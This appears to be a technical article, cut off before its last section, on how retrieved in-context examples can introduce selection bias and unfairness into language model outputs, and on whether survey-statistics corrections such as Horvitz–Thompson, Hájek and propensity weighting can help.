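# How the choice of in-context examples biases language models, and whether statistical corrections help

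## Retrieved examples, sampling and selection bias

People can steer a large language model without retraining it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which the model tends to follow when it handles a new case. A person may choose these examples, but often a search program retrieves a new handful for each question from a collection of hundreds or thousands. Either way, the model sees only a small sample of the available examples, and statisticians have studied for about a century how samples can misrepresent the whole they are drawn from. If most of the chosen examples come from one group of people, or from cases that ended the same way, the model's answers may be biased against underrepresented groups or towards the conduct shown in the examples.

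### Learning from the prompt

Researchers call this kind of steering in-context learning. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual layout as *k* demonstrations, each pairing an input with its answer, followed by a new input with the answer left blank. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, don't change. The prompt below is a simplified version of one that Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023) used to sort tweets by mood in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*.

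```
Post: Got the job, I start on Monday!     Happy or sad: happy
Post: Missed the last train home again.   Happy or sad: sad
Post: Grandma worked out video calls!     Happy or sad:
```

Two demonstrations are enough here to convey the task, the permitted answers and the layout, but they can also convey patterns that nobody intended. Luo and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which reordering the demonstrations moved performance on some tasks from near chance to the best then known. They also cite work from 2021 in which models favoured answers that appeared near the end of the prompt. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the effect sizes can't be applied to current models.

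### How a retriever picks examples

Early systems used the same demonstrations for every query, either written by hand or drawn at random. *Improving few-shot named entity recognition for large language models* points out that these fixed examples may look nothing like the input text, in which case performance varies widely. A retriever instead searches the example pool, a stored collection of inputs with their answers, and chooses new demonstrations for each query.

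The common method starts with an encoder, a smaller neural network that turns a text into an embedding: a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system encodes the whole pool in advance and the query when it arrives. It then scores each pool item by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths:

cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

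If each list has two numbers, a query at (3, 4) scores 24/25, or 0.96, with an item at (4, 3) and 0 with an item at (−4, 3). The system sorts the pool by score and copies the top *k* items, with their answers, into the prompt.

An older method, BM25, works on keywords. In the form that *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) gives, an item's score is a sum over the words *t* of the query:

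score = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/L̄))

IDF(t) is larger for words that few items contain, f is the number of times the word occurs in the item, L is the item's length and L̄ is the average length in the pool. The constant k₁ (unrelated to the *k* of top-*k*) controls how quickly the gain from repeating a word levels off, and b controls how heavily long items are penalized. With k₁ = 1.5, a word that occurs three times in an item of average length adds 1.67 times as much to the score as it would if it occurred once, and further repetition can't raise this above 2.5 times. BM25 needs little computing and is easy to deploy but, as *Dr.ICL* (2023) points out, it doesn't take context into account. "My bus never came" and "the train was late" share no words, so BM25 gives the pair a score of zero. A neural retriever would probably place them close together, but it needs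 more memory and computing.

Besides choosing examples by similarity, a developer can draw them at random, or sort the pool into clusters of similar items and take one from each for variety. The developer can also set a quota for each group, as Aguirre and colleagues did in one of their tests by drawing five biographies of women and five of men.

Retrieving in-context examples differs from the more familiar use of retrieval, in which a system fetches documents for the model to base its answer on. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* distinguishes the two because examples give the model a pattern to imitate rather than evidence for its answer.

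### How common the practice is

Large vendors now offer example retrieval as an ordinary product feature. Google Cloud's *Example Store overview* describes a store of examples that developers search by cosine similarity. Microsoft's *Example queries* describes a data agent, an assistant for querying databases, that automatically fetches the most relevant stored pairs of question and query, typically four. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* reuses stored pairs in much the same way.

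How often applications use in-context examples is hard to measure. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) found examples of any kind in 19.9% of 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications, in a collection dating from January 2024. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) analysed 57,640 prompts from public code, and demonstrations of the desired output made up 3.34% of the prompting techniques it identified. That figure is a share of techniques, not prompts, so it does not contradict the 19.9%. Both studies took prompts from source code, where examples that a retriever inserts while the program runs do not appear.

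The investment firm Amplify Partners surveyed more than 1,000 engineers for *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), and almost half said they used some form of retrieval, a category that includes document search. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 70% of the deployed AI agents in its survey relied on prompting off-the-shelf models without tuning their weights. For most such teams, the prompt is therefore the main way to change how the model behaves. Retrieval in general is common, and writing examples into the code is a minority practice, but none of these counts isolates retrieved examples.

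### Two stages of sampling

Suppose a town council wants to know whether its 10,000 adults want the library open in the evening. Those adults are the target population, the set of cases that the sample should represent. During the day, 6,000 are out at work and 4,000 are at home. Callers ring on weekday afternoons and reach 5% of the workers and 20% of those at home. These percentages are inclusion probabilities, each person's chance of being sampled. If 70% of the workers and 30% of those at home want evening hours, true support is 54%. The callers record only 41% because they reach 300 workers and 800 people at home.

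That error is selection bias, which occurs when the chance of being included in a sample varies with what the survey measures. Making twice as many calls on the same afternoons would produce 41% again and create more false confidence. The usual correction weights each answer by one divided by that person's probability of inclusion, but researchers seldom know these probabilities in real surveys. Pan and colleagues warn that their sample probably overrepresents the researchers' own professional networks, and that company policy decided which teams gave interviews. If secretive companies also build their agents differently, the 70% figure is off by an amount that nobody can calculate from the responses.

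Demonstrations go through this kind of filter twice. First, some of the world's cases enter the pool. Then the selection rule picks some of those for the prompt. A case's chance of becoming a demonstration is its chance of entering the pool multiplied by its chance of selection once there.

Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients belong to group B and the rest to group A, but only 100 of the 1,000 records in the example pool come from group B. Drawing eight records at random gives each record a 0.8% chance of inclusion, but leaves group B out of the prompt 43% of the time. If the pool matched the clinic's patient mix, that would happen about 6% of the time. A quota of four records per group raises the chance of inclusion to 4% for each group B record and lowers it to 0.44% for each group A record. With top-*k* retrieval, the query determines which eight records appear, so a record's inclusion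 probability is the share of incoming queries for which it ranks among the top eight. That share may be zero for a record that resembles no common query.

Gaps in an example pool are often easy to identify but hard to fill. Basmov and colleagues note that their collection could not include closed-source projects, and they searched only Python files that used either of two popular programming interfaces. A developer who turned that collection into an example pool would inherit both gaps, whichever retriever they used. Ordinary maintenance can also skew a pool. Google Cloud suggests adding a corrected example whenever the model responds unexpectedly. This is a sensible way to fix errors, but over time it probably fills the pool with cases the model once got wrong.

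*Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured the demographic balance of examples selected for glaucoma diagnosis prompts from a set of eye images with clinical notes. The measure was the largest group's share of the selected examples minus the smallest group's share. For gender, the gap was 11 percentage points with random selection and 12 with similarity search. For ethnicity, it was 86 and 82. Random selection doesn't favor any group, so the 86-point gap comes from the pool, and similarity search reduced it by only 4 points.

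An unrepresentative prompt can still be a good one. Luo and colleagues define a retriever's purpose as finding the demonstrations that make the correct answer most probable. For a patient with a rare condition, the eight nearest records are a very poor sample of the clinic's patients but may be a very good sample of patients like this one. A claim of selection bias therefore needs to specify which population the examples should represent. Under Google Cloud's guidance, the store as a whole must be representative of users' queries, and each example must be relevant to the current query. Selection is worrying when it leaves out some groups or outcomes among equally relevant records. How much this matters depends on whether records are selected using only the features the model sees (selection on inputs) or also the answer itself (selection on outcomes).

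Machine-learning papers also use "selection bias" to mean a model's preference for certain option letters in multiple-choice questions. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested llama-30B on 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across A, B, C and D. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Demonstrations can shift this preference, but it comes from how the model answers, not from how the examples were sampled.

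### Measuring the damage

Researchers compare the model's predictions across groups to see whether a choice of examples disadvantages any of them. Suppose a model screens loan applications from two groups of 100 people, and the lender later learns who would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 45 | 24 |
| Would default | 50 | 60 |
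| Would default, and the model approves | 15 | 12 |

The model approves 60% of group A and 36% of group B. The demographic parity difference is the highest approval rate minus the lowest, here 0.24, and the demographic parity ratio is the lowest divided by the highest, here 0.60. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the guide to the widely used software package Fairlearn, defines both. Equal treatment in this sense means a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. Neither number depends on who would repay. A model that approved exactly the applicants who would repay would approve 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and would still have a difference of 0.10.

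The equalized odds difference is calculated using the true outcomes. Among people who would repay, the model approves 90% in group A and 60% in group B, a gap of 0.30 in true positive rates. Among people who would default, it approves 30% and 20%, a gap of 0.10 in false positive rates. The equalized odds difference is the larger gap, 0.30. Aguirre and colleagues use only the gap in true positive rates and subtract it from one, so this model would score 0.70 on their scale, where higher is fairer.

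Li and colleagues use the accuracy gap, the difference between groups in how often the model is right. The model's decisions are correct for 80 people in group A (45 approvals and 35 refusals) and 72 in group B, a gap of 8 percentage points.

A model can have a small fairness gap and still be useless. For example, a model that approved every applicant would score a perfect 0 on both the demographic parity difference and the equalized odds difference. Aguirre and colleagues found that their fairest models often performed worse than random guessing, and they disregarded those models' fairness scores. Small groups also make the measurements noisier. If group B has 40 creditworthy applicants, changing the decision for one of them moves the group's true positive rate by 2.5 percentage points.

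A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by assigned probability, then averages the gaps between the mean probability and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 75 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and 55 are right, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error is 0.10.

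Pooling groups can hide calibration error. Suppose a model's predictions have 80% confidence for 100 people in each of two groups, and it is right about 90 people in the first group and 70 in the second. Its overall calibration error is zero, but the error within each group is 0.10, because the predictions are underconfident for the first group and overconfident for the second.

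## Theory: when a skewed choice of examples changes the answer

A skewed set of examples can still show the right relation between inputs and answers. Suppose a lender's retriever fetches ten city applications for every village one, regardless of whether the lender approved them. There will be few village examples, but their approval rate will be right on average. If the retriever instead picks approved applications more often, the approval rate will be too high, and fetching more examples won't fix it.

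### Selection on inputs and selection on outcomes

Let x stand for the features the model sees, y for the answer, and S = 1 for a record that reaches the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the mix of answers among the chosen records with features x:

P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y | x) · P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x)

Under selection on inputs, two records with the same features have the same inclusion probability whatever their answers. P(S = 1 | x, y) then equals P(S = 1 | x), the two terms cancel, and the chosen records show the true P(y | x). Under selection on outcomes they don't cancel. The denominator is the same for every answer, which leaves

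P(y | x, S = 1) ∝ P(y | x) · P(S = 1 | x, y)

Suppose loan applicants are identical except for their group, and a lender approved half of them in each group. In group A, the retriever picks approved records with probability 0.3 and refused ones with probability 0.1. From 1,000 group A records, it picks an average of 150 approvals and 50 refusals, so 75% of the examples are approvals. In group B, it picks both kinds at the same rate, so 50% of the examples are approvals. A model that copied these rates would approve group A applicants at a rate 25 percentage points higher than identical group B applicants, although the lender treated both groups alike.

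The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two inclusion probabilities. Here the ratio is 3, so the odds of approval appear three times as high as they really are. A true approval rate of 10% would appear as 25%, and a true rate of 90% as 96%. A developer who knew both probabilities could undo the distortion with the same kind of weights that would correct the library survey.

Developers can select examples by outcome without meaning to. For instance, a retriever might search the loan officer's notes, which the prompt leaves out, and return more approved cases because their notes read more like a new application. Or staff might save only the cases that went well, so the pool is skewed before any examples are chosen from it.

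Selection on inputs produces what machine-learning researchers call covariate shift, which *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of responses given the inputs stays the same. The nearest term for selection on outcomes is label shift, which *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) describes as a difference between the label distributions in training and testing. This match is looser because selecting on inputs alone can also change the mix of labels. For example, a retriever that selects more rich applicants will also fetch more approvals, even if it doesn't use the decision to choose examples.

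*Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports an extreme case of skewed answers from an earlier selection method, Latent-Bayesian. The method chose demonstrations for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how a passage continues. Correct answers in the pool of 50,000 questions were spread almost evenly over A, B, C and D. Among the 128 demonstrations the method picked, the correct answer was A eight times, B never, C 45 times and D 75 times. Weighting these demonstrations can't make up for the missing B answers. Weighting corrections require positivity, meaning that every relevant case has an inclusion probability above zero.

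The text of a HellaSwag question determines which letter is right, so the choice of questions can't change P(y | x), and the skew is not, strictly speaking, selection on outcomes. But a model that relies on how often each letter has appeared would still learn to avoid B. In practice, x has to mean the features the model actually uses, which may be very coarse when there are only a few examples.

### Why selection on inputs matters with few examples

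The cancellation holds at each value of x separately, and eight demonstrations can't cover many values. Suppose the lender approves 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners. A prompt with four of each will contain four approvals on average. With seven high earners and one low earner, the average rises to 5.8 approvals, or 73% of the examples. The records all accurately reflect the lender's policy, but only one shows how it applies to low earners. A model that relies mainly on the overall approval rate in the prompt will overestimate the next low earner's chance of approval.

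A small set of demonstrations can also fit several rules. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Comparable Demonstrations Are Important in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-3.5 four labelled film reviews and asked it to write the instruction that would produce those labels. One typical faulty answer described the task as judging reviews of comedies, and another described it as giving an overall evaluation of a text. A current model would probably recognise sentiment analysis at once, but the ambiguity comes from the examples and would remain for a less familiar task.

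More demonstrations reduce the problem if they add new information. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) compared random, keyword and embedding-based selection for detecting illicit promotions with a Mistral model. The gap between the methods narrowed gradually, starting at about 32 examples. In *From Compression to Expression* (2025), adding new examples to the prompt raised accuracy, while repeating old ones barely changed it. Similarity search tends to return near-duplicates, which probably help more than exact repeats but less than varied examples.

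### Attention as a weighted average

To say how large these effects should be, one needs some model of what a language model does with its examples. Attention suggests one. It is the mechanism by which a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, draws on earlier parts of the prompt. An attention head scores each earlier position against the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the contents of those positions. In the simplest case each position is one demonstration, with input xᵢ and answer yᵢ, and the head's output is

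m̂(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) · yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

The kernel K gives more weight to examples nearer to x. Statisticians have used this formula, called Nadaraya–Watson regression, since 1964. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (Fokoué, 2026) sets out the algebraic identity for a single head with fixed projections, the learned matrices that encode inputs and answers. *Local Linear Attention* (Zuo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) derives a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel when the model rescales its encodings to a standard length, because the distance between two encodings then depends only on their dot product.

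The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. In *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026), h is the square root of the attention temperature, the number that divides the scores before the head turns them into weights. A smaller h reduces bias but increases variance, because fewer examples count towards the prediction. According to *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024), pretraining a simplified attention model on regression tasks amounts to learning a good bandwidth for those tasks.

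This average has a known bias, which Fan (1992), in *Design-adaptive Nonparametric Regression*, breaks into two parts. For one input dimension and a Gaussian kernel with standard deviation h, it is approximately

bias ≈ h² · [ ½ m″(x) + m′(x) · f′(x) / f(x) ]

Here m(x) is the true average answer at x and f(x) is the density of examples there. The first part comes from the curvature of m. The second is the product of the slope of m and the relative slope of f. If examples are denser on one side of x, more of the neighbours lie on that side, and the average shifts towards their answers. The lecture notes *Asymptotic properties* call this dependence on the density "design bias".

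So selecting examples by their inputs can by itself create a gap between groups. Suppose the chance of approval rises by 0.1 for every extra £10,000 of income in both groups, and the bandwidth is £10,000. In group A, examples become more common as income rises, with f′/f equal to 0.5 per £10,000. In group B, they are evenly spread across incomes. The formula gives a bias of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points, for group A and none for group B, even though every example has the right answer.

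Adding data is a weak remedy. One of Fan's simulations used tightly clustered inputs to compare the kernel average with a local linear fit, which fits a sloping line around x instead of a flat average. With 100 data points, the kernel average had about 1.9 times the squared error of the local linear fit. With 400 points, both methods had smaller errors, but the ratio had grown to about 2.7. The local linear fit does better because it removes the density term.

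The bias is worst at the edge of the data, where all the neighbours are on one side. A member of a group that hardly appears among the demonstrations may well be at such an edge. Zuo and colleagues prove that, if the true function is steep near the edge, the mean squared error of a kernel average shrinks no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), where n is the number of examples and d the number of input dimensions. Local linear regression achieves a faster rate, n^(−4/(d+4)), and they build a new form of attention on it.

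In the example with 75% approvals, a kernel that separates the groups predicts 75% for group A and 50% for group B. A kernel that ignores group membership, given equal numbers of examples from each group, predicts 62.5% for both, which is too high but leaves no gap between them. The same skew can therefore cause either unfairness or general miscalibration, depending on which features the model uses to measure similarity between cases.

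This is only a rough description of a full language model. Fokoué's bias formula assumes independent examples and a density that never reaches zero, but a retriever violates the first assumption and often the second. Large models also stack many layers with other computations between them. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that Nadaraya–Watson regression measures similarity only by the distance between inputs, whereas attention uses the answers to help learn its measure of similarity.

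### Examples as evidence

The Bayesian account starts from pretraining. A model meets many kinds of task there and acquires a prior, a set of expectations about which tasks are likely. The demonstrations then serve as evidence about which task the prompt contains. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) writes the prediction as

p(y | x, C) = ∫ p(y | x, Z) · q(Z | C) dZ

where C is the set of demonstrations, Z is the unknown task and q(Z | C) is the posterior, the prior after updating on the demonstrations. Xie and colleagues put forward an influential version in 2022. As *Position* (2026) summarises it, they assumed that each training document has a hidden concept behind it, and showed that a transformer must implicitly infer such concepts to predict the text well. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the idea to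 large models in practical settings.

Bayesian and kernel predictions depend differently on the number of examples. The table uses group A's demonstrations, 75% of which are approvals, and assumes a prior centred on the true rate of 50%. A prior "worth" four cases has the same effect as if the model had already seen two approvals and two refusals.

| Demonstrations | Kernel average | Bayesian, prior worth 4 cases | Bayesian, prior worth 100 cases |
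|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (6 approvals) | 75% | 67% | 52% |
| 80 (60 approvals) | 75% | 74% | 61% |
| 800 (600 approvals) | 75% | 75% | 72% |

A good prior protects against a skewed prompt only while the prompt is short. As examples accumulate, the Bayesian prediction approaches the wrong rate they imply, with growing confidence. A bad prior can persist even when the examples are balanced. If pretraining has given the model a prior of 30% approvals in group B, with a weight of 100 cases, then eight evenly split demonstrations raise its estimate only to about 31%.

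For an ideal Bayesian, selection on inputs causes no bias that needs correcting. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* assumes that the inputs carry no information about the task. Under that assumption, a lopsided choice of inputs doesn't change what each answer is evidence for, though predictions are less precise where examples are missing and stay close to the prior. Selection on outcomes does change what each answer is evidence for. Someone who knew that approvals were three times as likely as rejections to be selected would expect a true approval rate of 50% to appear as 75% in the prompt, and would infer the right rate, but ordinary prompts don't describe the selection rule.

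*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the error of in-context learning into a "Bayes gap", the distance between the trained model and the ideal predictor, and a posterior variance that shrinks as the context grows. This gives reason to expect longer prompts to help only if the examples are a fair sample of the task, but in the table, a longer prompt makes the result worse.

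Language models do not always update their predictions as an ideal Bayesian would. Suppose a Bayesian gives the next applicant a 60% chance of approval, then imagines the outcome and updates on it. Averaged over the imagined outcomes, the prediction for the following applicant must still be 60%, a condition called the martingale property. In 2024, Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this condition on synthetic tasks. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that they concluded such models are not Bayesian in general. The newer paper also describes a way to stabilise the predictions until they satisfy the condition, so the failure may be partly fixable.

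Departures from Bayes can also be useful. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on linear rules in ten dimensions. Each model saw only rules pointing within a certain angle of a fixed direction. Models trained with angles up to about 120 degrees worked well only on the kinds of rule they had seen, while those trained with larger angles handled every direction, including those missing from training. A strict Bayesian with the same training would give the missing rules zero probability and could do no better than choose the nearest permitted one. On familiar rules with few examples, though, the narrowly trained models beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, as a strong and correct prior should allow. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites similar evidence from 2023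 that the method a transformer effectively applies to linear regression changes with the diversity of its pretraining tasks.

### When the prompt departs from pretraining

Most 2025 and 2026 theory on distribution shift compares pretraining with the prompt as a whole. A skewed selection rule instead creates a mismatch between the demonstrations and the query, which fewer results address. The main results in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) explicitly assume no shift between the examples and the test data, and an appendix covers the case where there is one.

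Within their assumptions, the positive results are nonetheless strong. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, bound a pretrained transformer's error on new regression tasks by the sum of two terms. Only one depends on the shift, and it grows with √(χ² + 1), where χ² measures how far the test tasks have moved from the pretraining tasks. A χ² of 3 therefore doubles this term compared with no shift. A larger model with more pretraining data can make the term arbitrarily small. However, the bound assumes that the examples and the query within each task come from the same distribution, and a biased retriever violates that assumption. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) similarly shows, with a different measure of distance, that error with few examples stays under control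 when the test tasks are close to the pretraining tasks. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) proves robustness to distribution shifts for linear transformers, which replace the exponential scores of ordinary attention with dot products that take less compute.

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, ask for more. Under their strictest definition, a model must answer correctly for any query, given any examples that are sufficient to pin down the rule. A model with that property would be immune to selection on inputs, at least in tasks without noise. To test for it, they trained transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1 and then widened the range. These are the mean squared errors for straight lines:

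| Largest coefficient in the test | Transformer | Nadaraya–Watson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.000009 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 2.75 |

Ordinary least squares stayed exact throughout. The transformer was about 2,500 times as accurate as the kernel average on data like its training data, but about ten times worse on data far from it, so it is clearly not doing simple kernel regression. Naim and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a final normalisation step that caps the size of the output, and to attention that concentrates on a small part of the prompt. If a language model given eight demonstrations attended mostly to two or three of them, the make-up of those few would matter more than the balance of all eight.

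This collapse is consistent with the bound that Ma and colleagues prove. Coefficients above 1 had zero probability in training, so χ² is infinite and the bound holds trivially. This violates the positivity condition, applied here to tasks instead of records. The transformers in these experiments were small and learned only numerical functions, so the results can't show where a large language model would fail.

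Adjusting a model's attention temperature may repair some of the damage from a shift without retraining. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) derives the temperature that minimises error in a simplified linear model when the inputs, the tasks or the noise level have changed since pretraining. In kernel terms, this resets the bandwidth to suit the new data. The adjustment also improved question answering by GPT-2 and Llama2-7B, both old models, when the demonstrations were noisy. Because it changes how widely the model averages, it could reduce bias from distant examples, but no bandwidth will bring group A's 75% back to 50% if the nearby records have the same skew.

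### Which population should the examples represent?

Retrieving the nearest records is deliberate local sampling, which suits cases like the clinic's patient with a rare condition. A kernel average already gives distant cases almost no weight, and a retriever drops them before the model runs.

The bias formula gives a reason not to treat this as an error in itself. If a retriever selects on inputs, the density of chosen examples is the pool's density f multiplied by an inclusion probability π(x), and its relative slope is f′/f + π′/π. When the search is centred on the query, π peaks there and its slope is zero, which leaves only the pool's own slope, f′/f. The search also narrows the effective window. If π were a bell curve as wide as the kernel, h² would halve, and group A's bias would fall from 5 points to 2.5.

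People can still reasonably disagree about which population the examples should represent. Suppose a self-employed applicant from group B applies for a loan. The lender has approved 45% of self-employed applicants from group A and 30% from group B, and two-thirds of self-employed applicants are from group A. If the examples should represent self-employed people in group B, the right approval rate is 30%. If they should represent all self-employed people, it is 40%. The first target predicts the lender's past decisions more accurately, while the second ignores group membership. A retriever tuned to one target will look biased to anyone who prefers the other, and more data on past decisions would not settle the disagreement.

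Fan and colleagues took 12 demonstrations from a set of film reviews and tested GPT-3.5 on 500 new texts from each of several sources. Nearest-neighbour selection scored slightly higher than random selection on film reviews (96.3% against 95.6%), but lower on Yelp reviews (83.8% against 91.0%) and Amazon reviews (81.6% against 85.4%). Fan and colleagues suggest that similar examples teach the model details specific to films. Nearest-neighbour selection therefore works well for a film-review classifier but poorly for a general-purpose one.

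Another of their results suggests that the mix of answers was part of the problem. When they picked the nearest positive and nearest negative reviews separately, accuracy on Yelp returned to 91.0%, the same as with random selection. On Amazon it recovered to 84.4%, although with 500 texts the Amazon differences could be chance. Film-specific detail is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because choosing by class helped this much even though the examples were still the nearest film reviews in each class.

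Sometimes the best examples are those that single out the correct rule, even if they are not a representative sample. *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (Lin, Bharti and Lee, 2025) puts a list of candidate rules in the prompt and tests transformers on the smallest set of examples that identifies the correct one. If the candidates are "approve above £20,000", "above £30,000" and "above £40,000", a refusal at £29,000 and an approval at £31,000 identify the middle rule, however rare such incomes are. This works because the list is complete and the answers contain no noise. Neither condition is guaranteed with real lending records, and a model that treated those two cases as a representative sample would estimate that the lender approves half of its applicants.

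## Theory: corrections from survey statistics and causal inference

A prompt with six approvals and two refusals from group A suggests an approval rate of 75%, although the lender approved half of that group. Someone who knows how much more often the retriever selects approvals than refusals can recover the right rate from the same eight records by giving each refusal more weight. Survey statisticians have weighted samples this way since the 1940s. Their methods only partly apply to prompts, because they assume that the records were selected at least partly at random and that the final calculation can use weights.

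### Weighting by known probabilities

Horvitz and Thompson published the basic estimator in 1952. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, writes it as

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the sampled records, N is the size of the population, yᵢ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and πᵢ is the record's inclusion probability. The estimate, averaged over all the samples the selection rule could produce, equals the true rate as long as every πᵢ is above zero.

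In the lending example, the retriever picked 200 of group A's 1,000 records, selecting each approval with probability 0.3 and each refusal with probability 0.1. Cutting those 200 down to eight at random divides both probabilities by 25, to 0.012 and 0.004. Six approvals then represent 6/0.012 = 500 records, half the group.

A later version, named after Hájek, divides by the total of the weights instead of by N:

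μ̂ = Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ (1 / πᵢ)

Only the ratio of the probabilities matters here, so the original weights of 1/0.3 and 1/0.1 will do. The approvals count for 6 × 3.33 = 20 and the refusals for 2 × 10 = 20, which restores the rate to 0.5. Chance will often produce a different prompt, though, and then the two estimators disagree:

| Prompt | Unweighted approval rate | Horvitz–Thompson: approvals | Horvitz–Thompson: refusals | Hájek: approvals |
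|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 approvals, 3 refusals | 63% | 42% | 75% | 36% |
| 6 approvals, 2 refusals | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 approvals, 1 refusal | 88% | 58% | 25% | 70% |
| 8 approvals | 100% | 67% | 0% | 100% |

The Horvitz–Thompson shares add up to 100% only in the second row. In simulated clinical trials with missing data, *Estimation and Inference for Win Measures with Multiple Ordinal Endpoints* (2026) found that Horvitz–Thompson totals differed from 100% by up to 5.5 percentage points, while the Hájek shares always added up to 100%.

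Neither estimator is better for every purpose. Zhao notes that Hájek's usually but not always has the smaller variance. *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) compared the two on thinned-out financial data. The Horvitz–Thompson estimates had roughly twice the average error, but their uncertainty intervals were more reliable. In one market, they contained the true value 91.5% of the time, against 84.9% for Hájek. An attention head rescales its weights to sum to 1, so Hájek's estimator is the closer match for a prompt.

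Unequal weights cost precision. Kish's formula for the effective sample size, which Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, use in Meta's software for correcting biased samples, is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the prompt with six approvals and two refusals, Kish's formula gives 40² / (6 × 3.33² + 2 × 10²) = 6, so the eight weighted records are worth about six fairly drawn ones. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, which is false here, but its answer is close. An estimate from six fairly drawn records would typically miss the true rate by 20 percentage points. Across all the prompts of eight that this retriever could produce, the Hájek estimate typically misses by 22 points, and the unweighted rate by 29. Weighting is worth doing, but the weighted estimate from eight records is still very rough.

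### Estimating the probabilities

When the inclusion probabilities are unknown, a statistician can estimate them. In 1983, Rosenbaum and Rubin proposed the propensity score, the probability of inclusion given a case's features, P(S = 1 | x). The statistician fits a model, such as logistic regression, to predict which cases entered the sample, then weights each sampled case by the inverse of its predicted probability.

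Sarig and colleagues assume both positivity and selection that depends only on inputs, the second of which statisticians call "missing at random". A propensity score built from features alone therefore cannot correct the 75% prompt, because Group A's applicants have identical features and every record gets the same score, 0.2, and the same weight.

Sarig and colleagues recount that in 1936 the *Literary Digest* magazine asked 10 million Americans how they would vote, received 2.4 million replies and predicted a clear win for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won with about 62% of the vote. The mailing lists favoured richer people, and weighting by income could have corrected some of that bias. But research suggests that most of the error arose because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply, and weights based on income or region can't correct for that.

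A developer with an example pool is better placed than the magazine was, because the pool includes answers for the records the retriever did not select. Xia, He and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification*, let the inclusion probability depend on any variable known for every record, which may include the answer. A developer can likewise estimate P(S = 1 | x, y) by comparing the retrieved records with the rest of the pool, and use it to correct even for selection on outcomes. This corrects only for the retriever's choices. If staff saved only the cases that went well, the pool has no record of the others.

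Post-stratification needs no model of inclusion. It sorts the sample into groups and scales each to its known share of the target population:

w = P_g · n / n_g

P_g is group g's share of the population, n is the sample size and n_g is the number of sampled records from the group. For the clinic where 30% of patients belong to group B, a prompt with seven records from group A and one from group B has weights of 0.8 for each group A record and 2.4 for the group B record, and its effective sample size is 6.25. The sampled records must still be typical of their group. The formula fails if the prompt contains nobody from group B, because n_g is then zero. This happened in 43% of random draws from the clinic's skewed pool.

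Developers can use raking when they know only separate totals, such as the share of women and the share of people over 40, but not the share of women over 40. Suppose both shares should be half, and the prompt holds three younger men, two older men, two younger women and one older woman. Raking first weights the five men down and the three women up so that each group counts as four. It then does the same for age, which pushes the men's total to 4.08, so it returns to gender and repeats both steps until the changes are negligible. Sarig and colleagues warn against using raked weights for subgroups, because matching the totals doesn't guarantee the right number of older women. This matters for fairness audits that look at combinations of characteristics.

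### Importance weighting for shifted inputs

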